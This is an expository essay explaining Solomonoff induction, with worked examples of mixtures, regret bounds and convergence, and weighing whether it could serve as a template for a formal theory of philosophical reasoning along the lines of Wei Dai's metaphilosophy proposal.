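# Solomonoff induction as a template for a formal theory of philosophical reasoning

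## The proposal and the ideas behind it

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave a mathematical definition of ideal prediction. He was addressing what philosophers call the problem of induction, the old question of what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about the future from what they have seen so far. Solomonoff held that almost all such problems come down to extending a very long sequence of symbols that contains all the evidence. Predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven fits this form once someone has written the past observations down in a row. His solution, Solomonoff induction, assigns a starting weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, adjusts the weights as the symbols come in, and predicts by adding up the hypotheses' weighted predictions.

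Some writers hope that philosophical reasoning could be formalized as Solomonoff formalized induction. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, is foremost among them. By philosophical reasoning they mean how people answer questions that have no agreed method, such as whether insects deserve moral concern or what makes a choice rational. Nobody has such a theory yet. Solomonoff's work is a natural model of what one might look like, because induction also once lacked an agreed method and now has a formal definition, with theorems proved about it.

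### Programs, machines and priors

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer follows exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use the example of a string of one thousand 9s. A single line of code that prints a 9 a thousand times produces the whole string. A string of a thousand digits picked at random almost always needs a program that contains more or less the digits themselves. So the length of the shortest program that prints a string measures how simple the string is.

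Theorists make "program" precise by using the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A machine with the rules "change 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, move right, stop at a blank" turns 0110 into 1001. According to the Church-Turing thesis, some Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by a fixed procedure.

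The machine in that example does one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any Turing machine by taking a description of that machine as part of its input and imitating it. A laptop is an everyday example, since the same hardware can run a chess program or a tax program. There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages. The one a theorist picks to measure program length is called the reference machine.

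Something is computable if a program can work it out and always finishes. The sequence of every 74th digit of π is computable, though a person looking at the digits would struggle to spot the rule. The question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is not computable, since Turing proved that no program answers it correctly in every case.

The remaining ideas come from probability. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which one coin in ten has two heads and the rest are fair. Before any toss, the probability is 10% that the coin is two-headed and 90% that it is fair. These starting probabilities are called the prior. The coin then lands heads three times in a row, which always happens with a two-headed coin and happens one time in eight with a fair one. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then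 rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.10 for the two-headed coin and 0.90 × 1/8 = 0.1125 for the fair coin, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to about 47%. The predicted probability of heads on the fourth toss is the average of the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their updated probabilities, which is about 74%. A predictor that takes a weighted sum of many hypotheses' probabilities in this way is called a mixture.

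The method works poorly when the truth is not on the list. Suppose a trick device makes the coin alternate heads, tails, heads, tails. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, leaving all the probability on "fair". The predicted probability of heads then stays at 50%, even after a thousand perfect alternations, because updating can only move probability among the hypotheses included at the start.

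Solomonoff's remedy was the universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis some weight and, in its usual form, gives shorter programs more. "Alternate heads and tails" is a very short program, so it starts with a fair amount of weight and soon has most of it if the tosses keep alternating.

How much this achieved is disputed. According to Sterkenburg (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction*, Bayesians usually hold that no prior has an absolute justification, because every prior states assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. A truly universal prior would be an exception. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with a partial solution: one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, although it is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter go further, writing that one can now argue that the problem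 of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved. Sterkenburg comes close to the opposite conclusion. He argues that no method can be universal if a universal method must both match every computable predictor and be computable itself. The two sides hardly differ over the theorems, but they disagree about whether a definition that nobody can run counts as a solution. A definition of ideal philosophy would very likely raise the same dispute.

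Solomonoff's theory was rough at first. In his paper, he offered four models of induction and gave what he called "strong heuristic arguments" that three of them were equivalent. Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, developed the rigorous framework in 1970 and 1971. A theory of philosophical reasoning might reasonably start out loose too, though at present it is less developed than Solomonoff's four models were.

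### Dai's proposal

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) asked why human philosophy works at all. His evidence that it does came from probability and decision theory, where people went from having no concept of probability to Bayesian updating and eventually to the universal prior. The abilities behind this progress had no obvious use for foraging or farming ancestors, so their existence needs explaining. Dai hoped that puzzles like this would help with "the larger problem of understanding and mechanizing the process of philosophy". The post treats the universal prior as a product of philosophical progress, not yet as a model for a theory of it. Dai already thought the prior was probably wrong or incomplete, and added that an agent built on it could not notice the error.

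Nine years later, Dai returned to the question of what the process is in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). The essay starts from the working description already given, that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established methodology, and adds several overlapping ones. Philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, but it is painfully slow. People propose arguments, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments, and no fixed number of rounds seems to be enough. Because philosophy is so slow, Dai concludes that it is most useful when applied to methods. People used it to work out how science should proceed, rather than to settle scientific questions one at a time, and they likewise used it to develop logic for mathematics and decision theory for decisions. The next step would be to apply it to philosophy itself, which is metaphilosophy, the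 study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works.

Dai stated the aim most plainly in the comments below that post, when a reader asked what solving metaphilosophy would amount to. He replied that he imagined understanding what people are really doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy, at a level "on par with our current understanding" of doing mathematics or science, and ideally better. He also pointed to a known gap in the current understanding of science, so his standard did not require a finished theory.

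The link between this aim and Solomonoff induction is partly biographical. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai recounts that at about twenty he thought Bayesian probability and the universal prior "an elegant solution to the philosophy of science". Puzzles about copying and forgetting then led him to ask where probability theory comes from, which took him to decision theory. Decision theory in turn seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so by about thirty-five he had arrived at metaphilosophy. In a 2026 online discussion, he said that mathematics has a formalization in axiomatic set theory and natural science has one in Solomonoff induction, though both are far from complete, and that philosophy has nothing comparable. He challenged anyone who holds that philosophy is just another science to produce something like Solomonoff induction for philosophy.

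Wei Dai cares about metaphilosophy because he thinks that a powerful AI, or a civilization of humans and AIs, would probably waste most of the future's potential if wrong philosophical ideas guided it. When Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him in June 2026, the list of questions included whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he judges from comparable fields, such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, that solving metaphilosophy may take "at least multiple decades".

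Dai set the aim, drew the comparison with mathematics and science, and posed the challenge, but he has never published a formal theory of philosophical reasoning. The closest he comes to a model is a sketch in the 2019 post, in which a philosopher proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and meanwhile changes some hidden state that affects how the philosopher will propose and evaluate later. The sketch has no weights, theorem or definition of success, so any account of what would correspond to the prior or the guarantee in philosophy is a reconstruction. Others have begun to attempt one. *Try to solve metaphilosophy*, a short proposal presented as "largely Wei Dai's idea", takes as its model AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with optimal decision making. AIXI arguably captures much of human reasoning and action but has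 no counterpart to the human urge to ask what reasoning is, and the proposal suggests looking for a model that does. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* likewise refers to an "algorithm of philosophical reasoning", which it says is used in any research that lacks a settled framework, including research well outside philosophy departments.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objected that the concept is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it, which the commenter said is usually a sign of confusion. The commenter also doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, and suggested that people may just improvise from their starting assumptions and surroundings. Dai replied that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. He also admitted in the post that he was not making much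 progress alone. The second doubt is more serious for the analogy because Solomonoff had a clear target, since a prediction of the next symbol can turn out right or wrong. If philosophy has no right answers and no better or worse methods, there is nothing for a theory of ideal philosophy to define.

### What the analogy promises and what stands in the way

If there is something to define, a theory modeled on Solomonoff induction would provide a prior over all hypotheses. People doing philosophy tend to choose among the few positions that someone has already thought of. If the truth is not among them, they have the same problem as the coin-tosser with two hypotheses. A prior that gave some weight to every position anyone could state would remove that problem, because no true view would start with zero probability.

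Such a theory would also offer a performance guarantee. On any data, the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture provably exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, however long the data. The philosophical counterpart would be a proof that a certain way of reasoning does almost as well in the long run as any other in a very wide class. Nobody has proved a result of this kind about philosophical method.

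A formal theory of philosophical reasoning might also give practical reasoners an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff called his theory of induction a "gold standard", and Rathmanner and Hutter explain the idea with chess. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Chess programs search much smaller trees and judge the positions by rules of thumb, and in 1997 that was enough for Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Because the programmers knew what perfect play consists of, they knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Dai's complaint is, in effect, that nobody can say this about the shortcuts used in philosophy.

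Against these hopes stand three difficulties. Two of them already trouble Solomonoff's own theory.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, meaning that no program can compute its predictions, however long it runs. Perfect chess play, by contrast, is computable but would take too long. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this difference matters little in practice, since people need approximations in both cases, but they grant that useful approximations may be more likely when the ideal is merely infeasible. Solomonoff was more optimistic, writing in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* in 2009 that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction.

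Another problem is the choice of reference machine. For any string, however complicated, some universal machine has that string built in and can print it from a one-bit program. What counts as simple, and so gets a large starting weight, therefore depends on the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a nuisance that arises only with contrived machines. They ask for a "natural" machine, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The problem looks worse in philosophy, because a language with a single word for "whatever produces the most total happiness" makes utilitarianism very short to state, and such a language is not obviously contrived.

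The last difficulty, which may be the deepest, arises only when the theory is applied to philosophy, where observations are missing. Solomonoff's predictor learns entirely from the next symbol, which it receives after every guess, but philosophers have no comparable way to check whether free will exists. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says in *Can AI do philosophy?* that the biggest part of the challenge for AI philosophy is that the answers are "generally unverifiable". One candidate for the missing data is intuition, in the sense of a judgment about a case or principle that people do not infer from a theory. In the thread under *My take on agent foundations* (2018), the blogger zhukeepa proposed that philosophy is ordinary science with sparse and noisy data, and that the data are intuitions about what concepts should mean. Someone replied by asking where those intuitions come from, given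 that different people have different ones.

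## How Solomonoff induction works

### From hypotheses to a prediction

In Solomonoff induction, all data are a sequence of bits (0s and 1s) that arrive one at a time. Before each bit arrives, the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1.

A hypothesis assigns to every finite string of bits the probability that the data begin with that string. The hypothesis "all ones" gives probability 1 to any string made only of 1s and probability 0 to any string containing a 0. The hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips gives 1/2 to each string of one bit, 1/4 to each string of two bits, and so on. Two rules keep such an assignment consistent. The empty string must have probability 1, since every sequence begins with it. The probability of any string x must equal the probability of x0 (x followed by a 0) plus the probability of x1 (x followed by a 1). Mathematicians call an assignment that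 obeys both rules a measure, and write μ(x) for the probability it gives to x.

A measure μ determines a prediction for each next bit. If the data so far are x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x). Conversely, multiplying the probabilities that a forecaster gave to each bit as it came yields a probability for the whole string. So one can read μ either as a guess about how the world produces the data or, as Sterkenburg also does, as a method of prediction that makes no claim about the world. The two readings lead to different guarantees.

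The mixture of several measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on is their weighted sum:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The weights are all positive and add up to at most 1. Like any measure, the mixture predicts that a 1 will follow a string x with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), which is the same probability that Bayesian updating produces.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three hypotheses. "All ones" has weight 1/2, "alternating 1010…" has weight 1/4, and a fair coin has weight 1/4. The data are 1010.

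Theorists usually score the predictions with log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. A prediction made with certainty has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong.

| Data so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture | Probability the mixture gave to the latest bit | Loss on that bit |
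|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/14 | 1.49 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 9/32 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 17/64 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

After four bits, the mixture has assigned the data a probability of 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/16 = 17/64. The alternating hypothesis contributes 16/64 of this, so its updated probability is 16/17, and the coin hypothesis has the remaining 1/17. The mixture therefore gives the next bit a probability of 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34 of being 1.

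The alternating hypothesis assigned probability 1 to every bit, so its loss was zero. The mixture's loss was log₂(64/17), or about 1.91 bits, which is therefore its regret against the alternating hypothesis. Most of the loss came on the second bit, when the mixture still gave the most weight to "all ones". If the alternation continues for ever, the regret rises towards 2 bits but never reaches it.

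### Dominance and the regret bound

The ceiling of 2 bits comes from the weight of 1/4, and the proof takes only a few lines. Every term in the sum that defines ξ(x) is zero or positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x), for every string x and every hypothesis i.

This is dominance. Next, the total log loss of a predictor on a string x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to all of x, because the logarithm turns the product of the step-by-step probabilities into a sum. The regret of the mixture against hypothesis i is the difference between two such totals:

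regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μᵢ(x) = log₂(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ) = −log₂ wᵢ.

This argument holds for any x, whatever its length or source. In the example, the regret is at most 1 bit against "all ones" and 2 bits against each of the others, whatever the data. The regret against the coin reaches its 2-bit limit when the data are 1100. These data rule out both deterministic hypotheses, so the mixture assigns them a probability of 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64. Its loss is therefore 6 bits, compared with 4 for the coin.

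Despite the bound, some other predictor can do better than the mixture on any particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of nothing but zeros. A machine that can only print zeros predicts it without loss, while a mixture that also gives weight to other possibilities always loses something. The total extra loss has a fixed limit, however long the sequence gets.

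### Putting in every computable hypothesis

A general theory of prediction needs more than three hypotheses, so the natural next step is to include every computable measure. Since a program is a finite string of symbols, we can in principle list all programs and assign them weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and never add up to more than 1. Solomonoff proposed this mixture as one of his four models in 1964, and the proof above applies to it unchanged.

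No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, because it would have to recognise which programs always finish their calculations, and no program can do that in general. As a result, no program can even approximate the probabilities of the mixture of computable measures from below. Levin avoided this problem by enlarging the class of hypotheses in two ways.

He relaxed the requirement of computability to lower semicomputability. A function is lower semicomputable, or semi-computable for short, if some program produces estimates of its values that never fall and that converge to the true values, though the program doesn't show how close they are. He also allowed semimeasures, which are like measures except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. For example, a program that prints 1010 and then runs forever without printing anything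 else gives the string 1010 probability 1, but gives both 10100 and 10101 probability 0.

The first change has no effect without the second, because a semi-computable measure is automatically computable, as Sterkenburg (2016) notes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*. A measure's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1. A program can therefore raise its estimates until they add up to 0.999, and then no estimate can be off by more than 0.001. To go beyond the computable measures, one has to allow the probabilities to add up to less than 1.

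A program can list the whole class once the stalling programs are allowed, because it no longer has to identify and exclude them. The mixture over that list is itself a semi-computable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class.

The meaning of the missing probability is less clear. Some writers have read it as the chance that the sequence stops, perhaps because the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that if bits can encode every possibility, they should encode this one too, and regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. Solomonoff removed the gap by dividing the probability of each possible next bit by the sum of the two, so that they add up to 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that this never lowers the probability of any string, so dominance still holds.

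### The same predictor from random programs

The better-known definition of Solomonoff induction mentions no hypotheses or weights. It uses a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its input from one tape in one direction and writes its output on another. Such a machine can't go back and change what it has written, so further input can only extend the output. Take a universal machine U of this kind, and choose each bit of its input by tossing a fair coin. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

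M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p that make U print x.

A program is "minimal" if it would no longer print x with bits cut off its end. The formula follows from the coin tosses, since the chance of tossing any particular ten-bit program is 1 in 1,024.

Rathmanner and Hutter explain why short programs get so much weight. Suppose all 100-bit input strings are equally likely. Then 2⁹⁰ of them start with a given 10-bit program, and half as many start with a given 11-bit program. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's contribution, even though no one explicitly added a preference for short programs.

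This definition gives the same class of predictors as the mixture over semimeasures. Mathematicians had long known that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that the match is exact, except on the empty string, where the two conventions differ. Every universal machine yields the same function M as some set of weights, and every suitable set of weights yields the same function as some universal machine.

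One direction of the proof starts with a universal machine U, whose input consists of a code for some machine Tᵢ followed by input for Tᵢ. If the code is ℓᵢ bits long, random tosses produce it with probability 2^(−ℓᵢ), and U then behaves like Tᵢ fed with random bits. M is therefore a weighted sum of the semimeasures that the machines produce from random input, with weights 2^(−ℓᵢ). Levin had shown that monotone machines fed in this way produce exactly the semi-computable semimeasures. For the converse, one builds a machine whose codes reproduce the given weights. A weight of 3/8, for example, needs two codes for the same machine, one of 2 bits and one of 3, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

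*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives an inequality for M that expresses dominance in this new form. For any monotone machine T, M(x) is at least 2^(−length of T's code) times the probability that T produces x from random input. The regret against T is therefore at most the length of T's code in bits.

In the usual version of the mixture, the weight of a hypothesis ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. These weights are called the universal prior, although many authors use that name for M itself. With these weights, the mixture's regret against ν is at most K(ν) bits. If a hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the mixture never falls more than 100 bits behind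 it, even over a billion predictions.

### When the predictions converge on the truth

The main theorem of the subject, which Solomonoff published in 1978, is about the predictions themselves, whereas a limit on regret is about total scores. If a computable measure μ generates the data, then with probability 1 the difference between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true probability under μ shrinks to zero. The theorem needs "with probability 1" because a fair coin could in principle land heads forever, and the mixture would then become nearly certain of heads even though the true probability is 1/2.

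The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) derives the theorem from dominance in three steps. First, dominance limits the regret against the true source on every string, so it also limits the average regret when that source generates the data. Second, this average is the sum, over all predictions, of the expected extra loss from using the mixture's probability instead of the true one. These terms are never negative and their sum over an endless sequence is finite, so they must shrink towards zero. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, two sets of probabilities are close whenever this expected extra loss is small.

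*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives bounds on the mixture's error in terms of k, the length of a self-delimiting program for the source. The expected total of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35k plus a constant. If the source is deterministic, the probabilities that the mixture gives to the wrong next bit add up to at most 0.69k plus a constant. For a sequence with a 100-bit description, this limit is about 69 if we ignore the constant, so the mixture can favour the wrong bit only about 140 times over the whole infinite sequence.

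The deterministic limit follows from the regret bound because 1 − p is at most ln(1/p) for any probability p. In the example with three hypotheses, the probabilities assigned to the wrong bit on 1010… add up to about 0.98 over the infinite sequence, which is below the limit of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Convergence can be uneven. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of data that are all ones. After n ones, the mixture gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which depends on how simple the number n is. This probability is tiny after either 982,093 or 1,000,000 ones, but it is slightly higher after 1,000,000 because a rule such as "ones until the millionth, then zeros" has a short program.

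The limit on regret also becomes looser when people use the predictions to make decisions and care about something other than log loss. For any loss between 0 and 1 per step, Rathmanner and Hutter compare decisions based on the mixture with decisions by someone who knows the true source. They find that the square roots of the two expected total losses differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), where w is the weight of the truth. The extra loss from using the mixture is therefore no longer limited to a fixed amount and can grow with the square root of the informed person's loss, though it is still a vanishing share in the long run. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe and the informed person loses 10,000, the mixture could lose about 2,500 more.

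All of this assumes that a computable source generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter call that a very weak assumption, since every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg, however, sees little ground for turning computability, a notion about what people can calculate, into a constraint on the world.

Part of the theory still holds when only some of the data follows a computable rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Earlier work had shown that the mixture's errors on the predictable bits still tend to zero in such cases, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov worked out how fast. For some patterns the sum of the errors is infinite, although it grows very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but their bound on it rises exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern.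 They prove a much better bound for classification, in which the predictable bits are labels that a simple rule attaches to arbitrary inputs. For example, the rule for telling black-and-white films from colour ones is short, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complicated, so the classical theorem gives only a very weak bound. Their new bound depends on the complexity of the rule alone and grows only polynomially with it, provided that the rule runs within a fixed time limit.

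### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable for a source if its predictions converge to that source's true probabilities. Solomonoff's mixture is reliable for every computable source, so it succeeds if the world is computable, but this reliability doesn't guarantee success if the world isn't.

A predictor is optimal relative to a pool of predictors if its regret against each member stays below some fixed amount on every possible sequence. It can therefore do badly only on sequences where every member of the pool also does badly. Optimality requires no assumption about the world, because the proof of the regret bound works for any string. Suppose the data in the three-hypothesis example are 110110110…. None of the three hypotheses is right, and the mixture soon settles on the coin and predicts 50% from then on. The reliability guarantee doesn't apply, because the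 true source isn't among the hypotheses. But the mixture's regret against the coin, which is the best of the three, is still at most 2 bits.

Sterkenburg compares this with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work and tried to show that it works if any method does. The comparison holds only up to a point. Sterkenburg reports that the mixture does not always converge to the right predictions on a sequence when some member of the pool does. The proof only limits how far the mixture's total loss can exceed a rival's, and the limit is different for each rival. The mixture may fall a million bits behind a predictor that takes a million bits to describe without violating the guarantee.

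Optimality seems the better guarantee of the two, because it is easier to believe that all usable prediction methods are computable than that nature is. In 2016 Sterkenburg suggested that Solomonoff's predictor might represent the best we can do, but by 2026 he had concluded that this reading fails as well. The optimality claim compares every method people could use with one they can't, since the mixture itself isn't computable.

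### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone follows it. Someone who passes houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 expects the next to be 4, although a rule that adds the previous two numbers fits just as well and predicts 5. The usual complaint is that the advice is vague, because people disagree about what counts as simple.

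Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's theory makes Occam's razor precise. The universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, in line with the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data. It gives less weight to hypotheses with longer descriptions, in line with Occam's razor. A theory that fits the evidence only by storing it gets no advantage, since its description must be at least as long as the shortest description of the evidence. In the random-program definition, the preference for short descriptions comes from treating all programs of equal length alike. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

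Other writers draw a stronger conclusion from the convergence theorem. They argue that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations of the data and are reliable in essentially every case. Sterkenburg challenged this argument in 2016, using a proof by Wood and colleagues that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the mixtures that give a positive weight to every semi-computable hypothesis and to nothing else. Using one of these predictors therefore means assuming that the source is semi-computable, and "in essentially every case" means only "whenever the source is semi-computable". A mixture over any other countable set of hypotheses, simple or not, is likewise reliable when the source is in that set, so the argument does not show that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

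In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg points out that the proof of the guarantee uses dominance, not simplicity. Even the link with short programs depends on how one describes the predictors. One can feed the machine tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one and, with suitable universal machines, get exactly the same class of predictors. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s comes up about 35% of the time and a program of three 0s only once in a thousand, so the longer program is far more probable. A result from Wood and colleagues supports him. They show that some semi-computable semimeasures have the dominance property without being Solomonoff mixtures, and the convergence proof needs only dominance.

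I think Sterkenburg is right about the proof, but simplicity has two defences left. Yudkowsky (2021) presents one in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*. Total probability is finite and there are infinitely many ways to complicate a hypothesis, so the weights must eventually dwindle. A character in the dialogue objects that this would be true under any way of counting complications, even one unrelated to programs, and a commenter complained that the objection never gets a proper answer. I think the objection is good. The argument shows that almost all complicated hypotheses must have tiny weights, but someone could still give half of the total probability to a favourite hypothesis a million bits long, and dominance would still hold.

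The other defence is that, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out, any other reasonable prior leads to bounds that are about the same or weaker. A prior that gives half its weight to one hypothesis with a million-bit description does much better than the universal prior if that hypothesis is true. But a prior that singles out that hypothesis must itself have a long description, and its advantage can't exceed roughly the length of that description. This is a real reason to choose the universal prior, although it is the dominance argument again, applied to the weights instead of the predictions.

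The preference for short programs does affect how fast the predictor learns. If the truth has a 50-bit description, the mixture's total regret is at most 50 bits, but if the truth needs a million bits, the bound is a million bits. Solomonoff's predictor therefore learns quickly in worlds that are simple by the standard of its reference machine, but no theorem shows that our world is one of them.

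## What a universal mixture for philosophy would contain and guarantee

The regret bound holds for any list of hypotheses that have positive weights and assign probabilities to the data. A philosophical version therefore has to start with the list, but it is not obvious what belongs on it, since philosophers produce definitions, distinctions, arguments and whole systems. Some advocate treating definitions or conceptual schemes as the counterpart of Solomonoff's hypotheses. Another option is to use entire methods of reasoning, since his hypotheses can be read as methods of prediction. This option leads most directly to a theorem.

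### Definitions that fit intuitions

In the thread under *My take on agent foundations*, zhukeepa supported the suggestion that philosophy is science with intuitions for data with examples such as the theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from a few conditions that any sensible person's preferences seem to meet. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They proved that anyone who meets the conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In zhukeepa's terms, the conditions are the data and expected utility maximization is the hypothesis that fits them. Utilitarianism and deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences, each fit a good share of people's moral intuitions, though zhukeepa finds both lacking. On this view, philosophy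 makes progress when a simple new theory fits the data much better.

A program can list these hypotheses if people state them in a formal language, since each is then a finite string. As with computable measures, it can't pick out only the definitions that give a verdict on every case, so the list has to include some that don't. A definition's weight would depend on its simplicity, and could also be read as the probability that it is right before anyone has considered a case.

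A definition of rationality sorts choices into rational and irrational ones, but Bayesian updating also needs the probability that people would have a given intuition if the definition were correct. This requires an assumption about noise, for example that intuitions agree with the correct definition 90% of the time. Suppose one definition agrees with 18 of 20 intuitions and a rival agrees with 15. The data then favour the better-fitting definition by a factor of 9³ = 729, or about 9.5 bits, so it ends up more probable unless its description is at least 10 bits longer. If intuitions are right only 60% of the time, the advantage shrinks to less than 2 bits. The trade-off between fit and simplicity therefore depends on how reliable intuitions are, and philosophers disagree about that too.

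The economist Maurice Allais found a case where this matters. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No assignment of utilities allows both preferences. Defenders of expected utility treat one of them as noise, while critics treat both as data. In the thread, zhukeepa grants that philosophers agree far less than scientists about what the data are, but attributes this to confusion, not to anything subjective in philosophy. The reply was that philosophy is circular, because no foundations are generally accepted and anyone can challenge a theory by challenging its assumptions. If that is right, the mixture can't begin updating, because someone has to fix the data first.

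A worse problem with making this list universal is that, among all computable hypotheses about people's intuitions, the best predictor is probably a model of human psychology. Such a model could predict the choices in Allais's case from people's fear of regret, without addressing whether those choices are rational. Restricting the list to definitions plus random noise would exclude such models, but the mixture would no longer be universal. Definitions also leave out the arguments that make people revise their intuitions, and questions that depend on more than the meaning of a concept, such as whether insects feel pain.

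### A simplicity prior for answers

A comment on Dai's 2023 post comes closest to an explicit mapping between philosophy and a formal theory. The commenter, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed that an answer to a philosophical question is good if it seems intuitive, logically consistent and parsimonious after enough reflection. Reflection includes working through special cases and connecting the answer to empirical data.

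The criterion of parsimony then corresponds to a simplicity prior. Intuition corresponds to opaque reasoning in the core of a metacognitive agent (one that can reason about its own thinking). Consistency is arguably a way to test hypotheses the agent has learned.

Parsimony closely matches the universal prior, but the other two criteria fit Solomonoff's theory less well. His predictor receives its data from outside, whereas this agent's intuitions come from its own reasoning, so it partly produces its own evidence. His predictor also doesn't need to learn to check for consistency, because its definition assumes that it has already worked out what every hypothesis implies. Nobody has said how many bits of simplicity should count for as much as an answer's being intuitive, so two people could accept all three criteria and still rank the answers differently. Another reader objected that intuitions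 vary from person to person, which is one reason philosophers don't converge.

The commenter also doubted that philosophy is a natural category. On this view, philosophy consists of whatever subjects currently lack agreed criteria of success, and a subject leaves philosophy once it has them. Some subjects may lack criteria partly by accident, so they may have little else in common. The commenter would therefore start with a theory of agents and treat philosophical reasoning as a set of special cases, such as an agent working out a theory of agents to improve its own thinking.

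This doubt counts against any theory that needs philosophy to have a distinctive subject matter, but a universal mixture doesn't have to assume that it has one. Solomonoff's theory applies to predicting tomorrow's weather or the color of the next raven without defining meteorology or ornithology. A sufficiently wide pool of methods could likewise be applied to any question, whether or not anyone called it philosophical.

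### Ways of dividing up a subject

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis places the philosophical part of reasoning earlier, in the choice of concepts. Ruthenis defines an ontology as a small set of concepts that divides up a subject and supports accurate predictions about almost everything in it, as atoms, molecules and reactions do in chemistry. The old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston failed as an ontology because phlogiston would need positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn. Ruthenis counts finding an ontology as philosophical reasoning, but not applying one. For example, working out the global effects of an asteroid impact takes great skill, but it isn't philosophical reasoning in this sense because scientists already have the concepts they need.

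The formal version borrows from John Wentworth's work on abstraction. Describe a system by low-level variables L₁, L₂ and so on. A good high-level description H makes them independent of one another, at least approximately:

P(L₁, L₂, … | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

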